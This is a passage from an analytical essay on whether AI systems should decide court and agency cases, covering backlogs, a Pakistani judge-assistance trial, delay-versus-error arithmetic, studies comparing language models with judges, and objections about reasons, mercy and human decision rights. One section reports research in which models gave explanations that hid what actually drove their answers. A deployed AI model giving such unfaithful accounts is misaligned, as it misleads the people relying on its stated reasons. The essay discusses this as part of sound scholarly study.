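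The asylum figures are harder to dismiss. Hiring more judges would not reduce the variation, since each new judge brings another set of habits. Clearer guidelines might reduce it, as might having a second judge review unusual refusals. An AI system could probably bring the variation close to zero, but so could a system that refused every applicant. Consistency is worth having when the decisions are mostly right, and low variation does not show that they are.

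### Briggs's flood of claims

Briggs expects the burden on courts to grow soon. In his Oxford speech in May 2026, he predicted a "tsunami" of small and moderate claims by people without lawyers. A person can describe a grievance to a chatbot in no particular order and receive a passable claim, free or for a small subscription. Court staff and judges need far longer to read the claim than the seconds the chatbot takes to write it.

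Briggs sees few ways for the courts to keep up. The civil courts of England and Wales used to make an annual surplus of about £100 million, but they lost it in the pandemic and have not regained it. Taxpayers are unlikely to fund many more civil judges while the criminal courts have such a backlog. He also rejects raising fees to limit claims, citing the judgment that ended tribunal fees. He accepts that AI can summarise files and do research for judges, but he thinks this won't raise productivity nearly enough. The remaining option is to replace the judge with AI in some cases, which he says is for the public to decide.

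Briggs gives no figure for the flood of claims or for the productivity gains from assistance, and so far there is little evidence of either. Gowling WLG, a law firm that advises companies on such claims, says employers are already seeing more AI-assisted grievances, but gives no figures either. The record number of county court claims seems to come from parking companies, which could file in bulk long before chatbots existed.

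He may also have underestimated the problem, because chatbots can write defences too. The county court gave about 346,000 default judgments between April and June 2026, and a default judgment takes the court very little work. If one in ten of those defendants had used a chatbot to write a defence, the number of contested claims would have risen by about 35,000, or 42 per cent, with no increase in the total number of claims.

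### What assistance achieved in Pakistan

The best evidence on whether assistance is enough comes from the experiment by Mehmood and colleagues. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for passages relevant to a judge's question and cites them in footnotes to its answer.

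The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it in court work. A second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course. Judges who attended the lectures logged in about 56 times more than the group without JudgeGPT, while judges who received JudgeGPT and the general course logged in about 10 times more.

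Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and the lectures in spring 2024. They estimate that in a district with the median share, 20 per cent, the courts resolved 1,848 more cases that year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise. It's too early to know how many of the decisions higher courts will reverse.

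Only a fifth of the judges had the tool, so if the whole 6.3 per cent increase came from them, each resolved almost a third more cases, which is a surprisingly large gain. The average judge in the experiment decides 115 cases a month, so this would mean about 36 extra cases. But judges who attended the lectures sent only about 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks, or some 22 a month. It's hard to see how 22 prompts could lead to 36 extra decisions, and the researchers found no sign that the benefits spread to colleagues without access.

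Part of the gain may have another cause. Chance determined which judges received the tool first, but judges chose whether to enrol, so districts with many volunteers could end up with a larger share of their judges using it, and courts in those districts may have been improving anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found that the districts were similar beforehand, which makes this less likely. However, they have only one year of results after the change, and they built the tool they were testing. The direction of the result is credible, but its size is much less certain.

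Even on the generous reading, Briggs's view that assistance will not be enough is plausible where the shortfall is greatest. The employment tribunals receive 14,000 claims a quarter and dispose of 6,100, so they would have to dispose of 2.3 times as many to keep up. A one-third increase would take them to about 8,000. Briggs's view is unproven for institutions such as the county court, where new claims rose by 11 per cent in a year and the same increase might be enough for some time.

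The experiment also shows how an AI can gradually go from assisting judges to making their decisions. In about a fifth of their prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT for a substantial part of the decision, such as the right outcome or the reasoning for it.

### Are judges the problem, or the number of them?

A court can be slow because people take a long time to judge a case well, or because it has too few people to do it. Human judgment as such is very unlikely to explain the growth of the Crown Court's backlog, since judges did not become much worse at their work between 2019 and 2025. More capacity also seems to help. County court waits fell in the spring of 2025 although claims had risen by 23 per cent, and the courts minister pointed to the recruitment of around 1,000 judges and tribunal members, as the Law Gazette reported. The minister had an interest in claiming credit, but the improvement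 continued for a while. According to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*, the median wait for a small claims trial was 37.6 weeks in early 2026, more than five weeks shorter than a year earlier. In the next quarter it rose back to 41 weeks, and the number of trials was 10 per cent lower than in the same quarter of 2025.

Romania is a clearer case of understaffing. Dima (2026), in *Dosarele din instanțe ar putea aștepta peste patru ani până la repartizare*, reports that new cases rose by 22.5 per cent between 2021 and 2025 while the number of judges fell from 4,590 to 4,319, leaving about 750 posts vacant. A Romanian think tank projects that by the end of 2030 a new case could wait 52 months to reach a judge if the country limits judges' workloads and does nothing else, but two months if it fills the vacant posts. The think tank recommends 19 measures, including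 moving some debt claims to notaries, so filling the posts may not account for the whole difference.

The size of a backlog, though, seems to depend as much on how many cases are filed as on how many judges there are. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and 2.26 million pending cases, while Brazil has about four times as many judges per person and some 80 million pending cases. The two countries may count cases differently.

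An AI system that decides claims within a week for a small fee will also attract more claims. Some will come from people who used to give up, and serving them is one of the purposes of the change. Others will come from companies that find it worthwhile to pursue thousands of doubtful debts. The AI system can probably handle the extra claims, but if people may appeal to a judge, the queue can form there instead. With 100,000 claims and an appeal in 5 per cent of them, judges hear 5,000 appeals. If the number of claims triples at the same appeal rate, they hear 15,000.

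Defenders of transfer can reply that if nobody is going to pay for more judges, a person waiting for a decision will wait just as long whether the judges or the budget caused the delay. This is a fair reply from an outside reformer, but a weaker one from a ministry that sets the budget. The ministry itself decided not to hire more judges, so it cannot treat the shortage as unavoidable and then offer an AI system as the only remedy.

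### The price of a week

An invented example allows a rough comparison of delay with error. Suppose a court receives 100,000 claims a year. Human judges decide them after 50 weeks and get 5 per cent wrong, while an AI system would do so after one week and get 8 per cent wrong. Each error costs the wronged party £2,000.

The AI system makes 3,000 more errors than the judges, at a cost of £6 million. It also saves 49 weeks on each claim, or 4.9 million weeks of waiting in total. Dividing £6 million by 4.9 million gives about £1.22, so the AI system does better if a week's delay costs more than that per claim. More generally, if *d* is the cost of a week's delay and *c* the cost of an error, the AI system does better when

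49 × *d* > 0.03 × *c*

If each week saved is worth £10, the time saved is worth £490 per claim. The AI system is then the worse choice only if an error costs more than £490 / 0.03, or about £16,300.

Whether £1.22 is a lot depends on who is waiting. At 8 per cent interest a year, a parking company waiting for £100 loses about 15p a week and a buyer waiting for £400 loses about 62p, so on interest alone the slow human court is better for both. But if the buyer cannot afford another washing machine and spends £10 a week at a launderette, she is far above the £1.22 threshold. Some of her loss is the retailer's gain, because the retailer keeps the money in the meantime.

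At £10 a week, the AI system would beat the present court even if it got 29 per cent of claims wrong. Few people would accept a court with that error rate, so either £10 is too much for an average claim or £2,000 is too little for an error. For asylum, £2,000 is certainly too little, since a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

As a third option, suppose the ministry could hire enough judges to reduce the wait to 10 weeks, with the error rate still at 5 per cent. The table gives the yearly cost to the people in the disputes.

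| Option | Errors | Cost of errors | Total if a week costs £1 | Total if a week costs £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present court, 50 weeks | 5,000 | £10m | £15m | £60m |
| AI system, 1 week | 8,000 | £16m | £16.1m | £17m |
| More judges, 10 weeks | 5,000 | £10m | £11m | £20m |

With more judges, the human court is better than the AI system if a week costs less than about £6.67. Much of the AI system's advantage came from comparing it with a court that nobody had tried to improve.

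Most of the cost of hiring judges to shorten the wait is needed only once. To cut the wait from 50 weeks to 10, the court has to clear 40 weeks' worth of claims, or about 77,000. If each decision costs £200, an invented figure, that comes to about £15 million. The wait then stays at 10 weeks as long as the court decides as many claims as it receives. If claims later rise by 10 per cent and the number of judges doesn't, the wait grows by about five weeks a year.

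The table also leaves out the cost to taxpayers. At £200 per decision, human judges cost £20 million a year for 100,000 claims, and an AI system would probably cost much less. The saving could be larger than the £6 million that the extra errors cost. But the ministry can't use the saving to compensate the people who suffer those errors unless someone identifies the wrong decisions.

Finally, the example treats every figure as known. In real disputes, each side tends to weigh what is certain in its own case against what is uncertain in the other's. Supporters of transfer point to measurable delays and say that AI errors may never happen, while opponents say that the court is deciding claims today and the savings are only a supplier's forecast. It is fairer to give every uncertain figure a probability, whichever side it helps.

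Suppose the AI system is equally likely to get 8 or 20 per cent of claims wrong, an average of 14 per cent. At £10 a week, its expected cost is then £29 million instead of £17 million. This is still far less than the present court's £60 million, though more than the £20 million for a court with more judges. But the extra judges are uncertain too, because the ministry may not hire them. If the court would otherwise stay as it is, recommending more judges has a lower expected cost than the AI system only if the chance of their being hired is above about 78 per cent. A critic who prefers more judges therefore has to estimate how likely the ministry is to hire them.

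## Whether AI systems decide as well as the people they would replace

The comparison of delay with error used invented error rates of 5 per cent of claims for judges and 8 per cent for an AI system. Real rates are hard to get because in most disputes the judge's decision becomes the official answer, leaving no separate answer to check it against. Researchers have had to find substitutes, and much of the disagreement about whether AI systems judge well is about which substitute to trust.

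### Volokh's contest

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), published before any AI system could write a passable judgment, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test that compares a computer program with, say, ten average performers in some field. All of them carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. For an AI judge, the tasks would be to write judicial opinions, and the score would be how often those opinions persuade a panel of retired judges. The program only has to match the average because a court that replaces its judges loses ordinary judges as well as brilliant ones.

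Volokh chose persuasion over correctness as the test because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert may find several answers defensible, but an evaluator can always say whether an opinion persuaded her. An AI judge could apply the same test by writing the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimating how persuasive each one is, and adopting the most persuasive. In the washing-machine case, it would write one judgment for the buyer and one for the retailer, then issue the more persuasive one.

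If a program passes, it becomes hard to explain a preference for judges "proven to produce a worse work product", Volokh said in a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* A pass meets the proposer's burden of proof on one claim, that the system decides this class of case as well as the judges do. Anyone who still wants the judge then needs a reason unrelated to the quality of the opinions. The legal scholar Ian Kerr offered one to Axios: "The process is the point of the exercise." Comparing opinions cannot settle whether the parties are owed a human process. The proposer must also still meet the other burdens. If the system only equals the average judge, it does not improve quality, so all of the gain *G* has to come from cheaper or faster decisions.

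Because persuasion depends on writing as well as on merit, a system that writes better than the average judge could win the contest while deciding slightly worse. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of practice in resisting manipulation, and that if the reasoning convinces them, we can ask for little more. This would be more reassuring if the panel also read the system's best opinion for the losing side. If both opinions convinced the same evaluators, the contest would mostly have measured how well the system writes.

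The panel can also share the errors of its time. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, and failed to identify the error decades later. A panel of retired judges in 1857 might well have been persuaded by the opinion. Volokh accepts that human judges may have to step in when a case requires developing the law, so his argument is strongest for ordinary cases under settled rules.

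Salinas et al. (2026) ran a test similar to Volokh's on AI tutors in law. Law professors preferred the language models' answers to those of their colleagues, and flagged 3.53 per cent of the models' answers as harmful, against 12.06 per cent of the professors'. Models can therefore now win a contest of roughly this kind on at least one legal task. But a judge has to decide questions that a tutor may leave open. Salinas et al. also propose using another language model as the evaluator when extending the test to further models. This is sensible for tutors, but for a court it would remove the human panel whose agreement was supposed to justify giving decisions to AI.

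### Federal judges and language models on the same file

A second substitute is to test who follows the law in a case where the law gives an answer. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The file came in four versions. It portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or departed from it. This 2 × 2 design separates the effect of sympathy from the effect of precedent.

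Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Students who had taken part in the same experiment did the same. Sympathy affected the professional judges' decisions, but precedent did not. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o into deciding more like the judges and failed. They called it a "formalist" judge, meaning one that applies the rules and disregards everything else. The experiment included only 31 judges, so each comparison is between groups of about 15 and 16, which gives a rough picture of judges at best.

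The follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, relies on a larger experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2024), in which 61 federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to an invented case about a car accident. Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in an imaginary court in South Dakota, where a more flexible standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened and which party attracted sympathy. The judges followed the rule about 77 per cent of the time and the standard less than half the time.

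GPT-5 made no errors on the same case. Commentators reported that its decisions were 100 per cent legally correct, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every version, but some other models did not.

The experiment counts every departure from the law as an error, including departures under the South Dakota standard, where a judge may be using the discretion that the standard gives her. Its results therefore don't show that federal judges get half their cases wrong. The judges departed from the rule 23 per cent of the time and from the standard more than 50 per cent of the time. If the two groups were about the same size, over two-thirds of the "errors" fell under the standard. The departures from the rule are harder to excuse, although federal judges normally have law clerks to check points like this.

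The case may also have been in GPT-5's training data. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) summarised the experiment on a public blog two years before OpenAI released the model. GPT-5 need not have memorised the answer, since the question is not difficult for a current model. But testing it on a new accident case set in two other states would remove the doubt with very little effort.

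Neither paper concludes that courts should replace their judges. Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o resembled the students, who, most people would agree, were not qualified to be judges. Posner asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture whether they would want law students on the bench, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* If experience teaches judges when to set a rule aside, always following the rules may be a sign of inexperience. It's equally possible that experience only teaches judges that they can get away with bending the rules. The experiments measure how the judges and the models differ, but people who disagree about what judges are for will interpret that difference in opposite ways. *Silicon Formalism* ends with the question of whether the models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

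Posner gave further reasons for doubt in the lecture. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. It also learns from published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of judging and leave out motives and institutional pressures. Yet if judges don't decide the way the official story says, their stated reasons are not a reliable guide to their decisions either. It is harder to make the same reply to his remaining point, that judges work inside a hierarchy that responds to political and social pressure.

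How much this matters depends on the case. If the only question is whether a parking company sent its notice within the legal time limit, most people would be content to have an accurate law student decide it.

### Rules against fairness in the single case

Many cases are hard to decide because a clear rule leads to a result that seems unjust. Katz and Zamir (2026) studied this conflict in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, using six experiments with short written cases. They compared about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including some judges.

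Unlike the models, the people balanced law against justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by what is just, they disregarded the rules. Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying them with precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than the people.

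Suppose a guarantee requires buyers to report a fault within 14 days, and 1,000 buyers a year report it a few days late because they were ill. If half the judges excuse the delay, about 500 of these buyers get their money. Based on Katz and Zamir's findings, an AI system told to follow the law would refuse nearly all 1,000, while one told to do justice would pay nearly all of them, so one line in the instructions would decide claims that judges now decide case by case.

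Supporters of giving these decisions to AI can welcome this strictness. They can argue that if late buyers should be excused, somebody accountable should make that the rule for everyone, so that a refund doesn't depend on which judge hears the case. But a legislature that wrote a strict time limit may have expected judges to soften it, in which case a system that applied the limit as written would make the law harsher than before. The findings apply to models that their developers have since replaced, so a court would have to repeat the tests on the model it meant to use. The GPT-5 result gives little reason to expect newer models to be more flexible, although it comes from a single case.

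Katz and Zamir also found that the models varied much less than people did. But a model can give the same answer every time to one question and a different answer when the question is reworded. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion, and the models' interpretations had only a weak to moderate correlation with people's. Because a court would use the same form of a question for everybody, its results would look consistent, and nobody would see that a different form would have reversed many of them.

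A ministry can estimate an AI system's minimum error rate without knowing the right answer to any case. It can run 1,000 old claims through the system twice, using two equally reasonable wordings. If each claim has a single right answer and 150 claims get different results, at least one result for each of those 150 must be wrong. That is at least 150 errors in 2,000 decisions, or an average error rate of at least 7.5 per cent. The real rate may be much higher, because the test doesn't detect claims for which the system gives the same wrong answer both times.

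### Near the average judge

Criminal sentencing has no agreed right answer, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. Every model in the study deviated less from that average than the judges themselves did. The study treats the average as a minimal standard and concludes that models that beat that standard are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

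An AI system can be closer to the judges' average than a typical judge is and still be less accurate. Suppose that judges give 30 months on average for an offence, with a standard deviation of 8 months, and that an AI system always gives 25. The system is 5 months from the average, which is closer than a typical judge. Accuracy is often measured by the average squared error. For the judges, this is the square of the gap between their average and the correct sentence, plus the square of the standard deviation. The system doesn't vary, so its squared error is just the square of the gap between 25 months and the correct sentence.

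| Correct sentence | Judges | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 10² + 8² = 164 | 5² = 25 |
| 30 months | 0² + 8² = 64 | 5² = 25 |
| 40 months | 10² + 8² = 164 | 15² = 225 |

The AI system does better when the correct sentence is below about 34 months. Above that, the judges do better despite their variation, because some of them are severe enough. The result is still encouraging, since variation between judges is a source of error and the models vary less. But a system that copied the judges' average exactly would get a perfect score on this benchmark while repeating any mistake that most judges share.

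NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases as simulated jurors. The models were more consistent than human jurors and slower to find a defendant guilty, but they reproduced psychological biases that also affect people. These results suggest a risk of correlated error if a single model decided every case, because its bias would recur across cases, whereas a human jury's bias varies with its members.

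Grading law exams is a fair stand-in for the ranking of submissions that committees often do. In *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, Posner reports a very high correlation between his grades and those ChatGPT gave with little guidance. He and four professors from other law schools then repeated the comparison with final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, sometimes giving detailed grading instructions and sometimes few.

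A high correlation means that two graders put the exams in a similar order, even if their marks differ. If an AI system gave every student ten points less than the professor, the correlation would be perfect, but many more students would fail. This matters little to a conference committee that accepts the best 100 papers, because only the order counts. But if a committee awards a disability benefit to everyone above a fixed level of need, scoring every applicant ten points too low could deny the benefit to many people who need it. The law professors' grades are also only one opinion about each exam, so agreement with them again shows how closely the AI system matches people, not whether it is correct.

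### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions seemed easier to evaluate, because later events can show whether a judge was right. An American judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict what that person would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make the same prediction. It was a statistical model built for that one purpose, years before today's language models, but the study still helps explain why it is difficult to compare AI systems with human decision-makers.

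Researchers can see whether a defendant commits a crime after a judge releases them, but not whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released. They therefore can't confirm whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge jailed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the judges' own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

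Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 out of 100 while the strict one releases 80. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest ten. That leaves 80 released, as many as the strict judge released, and all their outcomes are known. If 6 of them commit a crime, against 8 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better whom to jail. In one of the study's simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no increase in the number of people jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were information.

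The method cannot show whether the algorithm would be right to release somebody whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also scores judges only on the outcome that the algorithm predicts, although a judge may have considered other things, such as a defendant's job or children. Researchers are still working on the first problem, known as selective labels, seven years later. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses newer methods for handling it, which Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated on real criminal-justice data.

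A benefits office also misses some of its mistakes. An audit may find people it should not have paid, but people it wrongly refused often don't come back. An AI system trained on such records would tend to treat refusal as the safer choice. In the washing-machine case, nobody will find out whether the court was right unless someone takes the machine apart.

### Words without an answer key

Some American judges hope that language models, because they are trained on vast amounts of everyday language, can at least show objectively how people use a word and leave less room for a judge's own preferences. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested consulting them on "ordinary meaning" in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

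Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reply that using AI only moves the subjective choices elsewhere. Somebody still decides how to word the question and how much context to include. Even if every judge had to use the same model and prompt, the results would still depend on the choices of the engineers who built the model, which are harder to see than a judge's. Pruss and Allen accept that a common prompt might make results more consistent, but they object to calling those results neutral.

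Pruss and Allen also deny that there is a fact about ordinary meaning for the model to report. Judges who rely on ordinary meaning usually define it as what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and that reader is imaginary. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested different prompts on the word "vehicle" and settled on asking GPT how many people in an earlier survey would have counted each object as a vehicle. Pruss and Allen think this reconstructed the survey but revealed nothing about what a legal rule means. Similarly, a survey could show how many people think that washing sheets from a holiday flat is "household use", but not whether the guarantee ought to cover it.

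A paper by Carissa Chen gives a further reason for caution. According to Harvard Law School's account of it, she sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that they do not currently interpret texts as people do. Pruss and Allen don't rely on such findings, since they assume for the sake of argument that a model could imitate ordinary readers well.

Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar material. If a model can simulate what laypeople would consider reasonable, a judge who departs from their view does so visibly and has to justify it. This is a good argument for using AI to assist judges, but it gives little support for replacing them, because it depends on a judge who can depart from the simulation and explain why.

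## What people are owed besides a correct decision

Suppose an AI system is known to decide guarantee claims as accurately as judges do. If the buyer of the washing machine rightly loses her claim, she may still want to know why she lost, who decided and whether anyone considered what she said. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who described adjudication as a procedure that gives the parties a special part in the decision by letting them present proofs and reasoned arguments. If Fuller was right, the court owes her more than the correct result. Several objections to transfer start from this idea, and none depends on the AI system making more mistakes than judges.

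### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a creature that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write in any case. It does so purely from statistical patterns in earlier texts. A court hires this "syntax monster", which orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the only true answer is that certain strings of characters tend to follow certain others. Tom wanted to know what entitles Chris to the money, and this doesn't tell him. The argument runs as follows:

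1. A valid judicial decision must rest on a reason of a kind that could justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.
2. AI systems reach their decisions through correlations, however accurate they become.
3. A correlation can predict a judgment but cannot justify it.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot make valid judicial decisions.

Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule satisfies the first premise, because "the rule requires it" is at least an attempt at justification. The premise doesn't apply to every job. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would let the monster replace an economist who forecasts markets, since a forecast needs no justification of this kind.

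An AI judge would write reasons too, and under Volokh's test they only have to be persuasive. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the decision isn't based on these reasons. Someone could write a persuasive justification even for a decision that a judge had reached by looking at the planets. He thinks this matters most when the law allows several results, because whether a result is right then depends partly on how the court reached it. If "household use" could reasonably be read either way, the court can't defend its decision to the buyer just by saying that it was correct.

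Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that his argument also counts against payment orders that a judge copies from a computer program. That would include the Estonian procedure for undisputed debts, where it's hard to see whom the lack of a rationale harms. He also calls it a powerful objection that juries give no reasons at all. One of his possible answers is that juries decide only questions of fact, which don't need this kind of justification. But if so, an AI system could decide whether the buyer overloaded the drum, and many small claims depend almost entirely on questions like that.

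The second premise is the easiest to attack. Ebrahimi Afrouzi claims that AI systems cannot follow a rule even mechanically, because they only predict what people would regard as right. Suppose a guarantee requires buyers to report faults within 14 days, and a system refuses a claim reported on day 20. If the system grants the same claim when someone changes the limit to 30 days, and this happens in thousands of similar pairs, the rule clearly affects its decisions. He could reply that this is only another correlation, but then it is difficult to say what a human clerk does differently when she compares 20 with 14. His answer is that people reason consciously, and that conscious reasoning does not reduce to processes in the brain. Because that claim about minds is disputed, it is a weak basis for deciding who may hear a dispute over €480.

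### Stated reasons and real ones

If a decision's real basis is what matters, human judges can fall short too. Sympathy affected the federal judges in the war crimes experiment, yet judges rarely cite sympathy as a ground for their decisions. In *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, Simon (2026) argues that the main strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and traces the violations to the same mental processes that make complex decisions possible. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this would discredit human courts without strengthening the case for AI systems. That is true, but a standard that both fail gives no reason to prefer the judge.

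We have no good reason to assume that an AI system's stated reasons are more faithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but newer ones can also change their answer to a legal question when only the question's format changes, and no judgment would cite the format as a reason.

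But unfaithful reasons are easier to detect in an AI system. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. A court can run this kind of test on an AI system, for example by rerunning 1,000 claims with only the claimant's name changed. If the system always gives the same result for an identical file, and 60 results change with the name, then something missing from the stated reasons affected at least those 60 claims.

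Razmetaeva (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the end of justice*, argues that human judges have the advantage, because one can always talk to them and find out what a decision was based on. "Always" is too strong, since the buyer normally gets a written judgment and perhaps a right to appeal, but can't telephone the judge a week later. She could ask an AI system any number of questions, but its later answers might be made up as easily as its first.

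The practical case for demanding reasons still holds. To challenge the decision, the buyer needs to know which rule the court applied, which facts it found and why it preferred one repairer's letter to the other's. An AI system can provide this information, and someone can check it against the file without settling whether the system truly reasons.

### A judge who could be the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror who could one day be the defendant is likely to think "there but for the grace of God", and the verdict becomes an act of self-rule because the community is judging one of its own members. They conclude that AI systems shouldn't judge people, at least in criminal trials, until AI systems can themselves be tried and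 imprisoned.

Better performance doesn't answer this objection. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that the objection is a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense.

The best reply to the role-reversal objection is in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023), which argues that role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, and that a court with AI judges might achieve those ends differently. If one of those ends is to prevent judges from imposing burdens they will never bear, legislators could serve it by deciding how an AI system treats late payment, since they may pay late too. But this works only if the legislators really control the system, rather than, for example, a supplier's engineer in another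 country who will never appear before that court.

Human courts also achieve only partial role reversal. A judge on a good salary is subject to the criminal law like everyone else, but will probably never claim a means-tested benefit. In the washing-machine case, the retailer is a company, and no company can sit as a judge. So the objection is strong for a jury trial but weak for much of what civil courts and agencies do.

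### Mercy, and justice by the form

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect role reversal to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, similarly says in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* that judging requires empathy with people's "failings and their follies", and that a judge's moral and emotional response matters as well as logic.

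It isn't obvious that a court owes anyone mercy. If a court should excuse a buyer's late complaint because she was in hospital, her illness is a reason that somebody can write into the rules. If mercy goes beyond all such reasons, a judge may grant it to one person and refuse it to the next, and the second cannot say she was entitled to it. Critics can answer that everyone should at least have a decision-maker who can be merciful and considers it. This is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't require a human to decide every case. A human panel with the power to waive penalties or shorten sentences could meet it, much as pardons do now, provided people know they can apply.

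In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish *equitable justice*, in which judges use moral discretion in individual cases, from *codified justice*, which puts standardisation above discretion. They expect AI to move courts towards codified justice. AI systems offer cheap decisions that at least look impartial. As people get used to these decisions, they may come to value uniformity more and to regard discretion as a defect, which would make the next transfer of decisions to AI easier to defend.

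Assuming that AI and human decision-makers are equally accurate can hide a change in what is being decided. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Suppose a benefits office must decide whether a claimant can live safely alone. To automate the decision, it replaces this question with 20 scored ones about cooking, washing and stairs. The AI system may then score every answer correctly, but it is no longer answering the question the office is legally required to answer. Paar (2026) goes further and concludes that accommodating AI judges would mean rethinking the judiciary's role in democratic societies, and law itself.

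There are good arguments for codified justice. Legislatures introduced fixed penalties and sentencing guidelines long before language models, partly because discretion mainly helped the people judges sympathised with. The gap between the asylum judges who granted 5 and 88 per cent of claims may be another reason to welcome standardisation. The objection to codified justice is strongest when nobody has chosen to standardise. Before transferring decisions to an AI system, a ministry can guard against this by recording how often human decision-makers depart from the usual result. If the AI system departs from it far less often, the ministry should have to defend the change.

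### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Some people say that anyone seriously affected by a decision has a right to a human decision-maker. European data protection law contains a limited version of this right. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* quotes it as the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the effect on a person may be significant. The law can create such a right whether or not people have a moral claim to it.

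Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for that moral claim. The first is accuracy across the population, which does not apply here because the human and the AI are equally accurate. The second is a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. The third is that the state may decide with too little reasoning or attention to the individual, and the fourth is harm to people outside the case. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which he thinks usually deals better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a system is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the people to whom it gives a 70 per cent chance of reoffending do reoffend.

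Letting individuals appeal to a human can increase the number of errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines that the people who appeal against exam grades are largely wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. As an invented example, suppose a system grades 10,000 students and gets 500 grades wrong. Of the 1,000 grades appealed, 100 are wrong. If human reviewers correct 80 of those but also raise 180 of the 900 correct ones, the number of wrong grades rises from 500 to 600.

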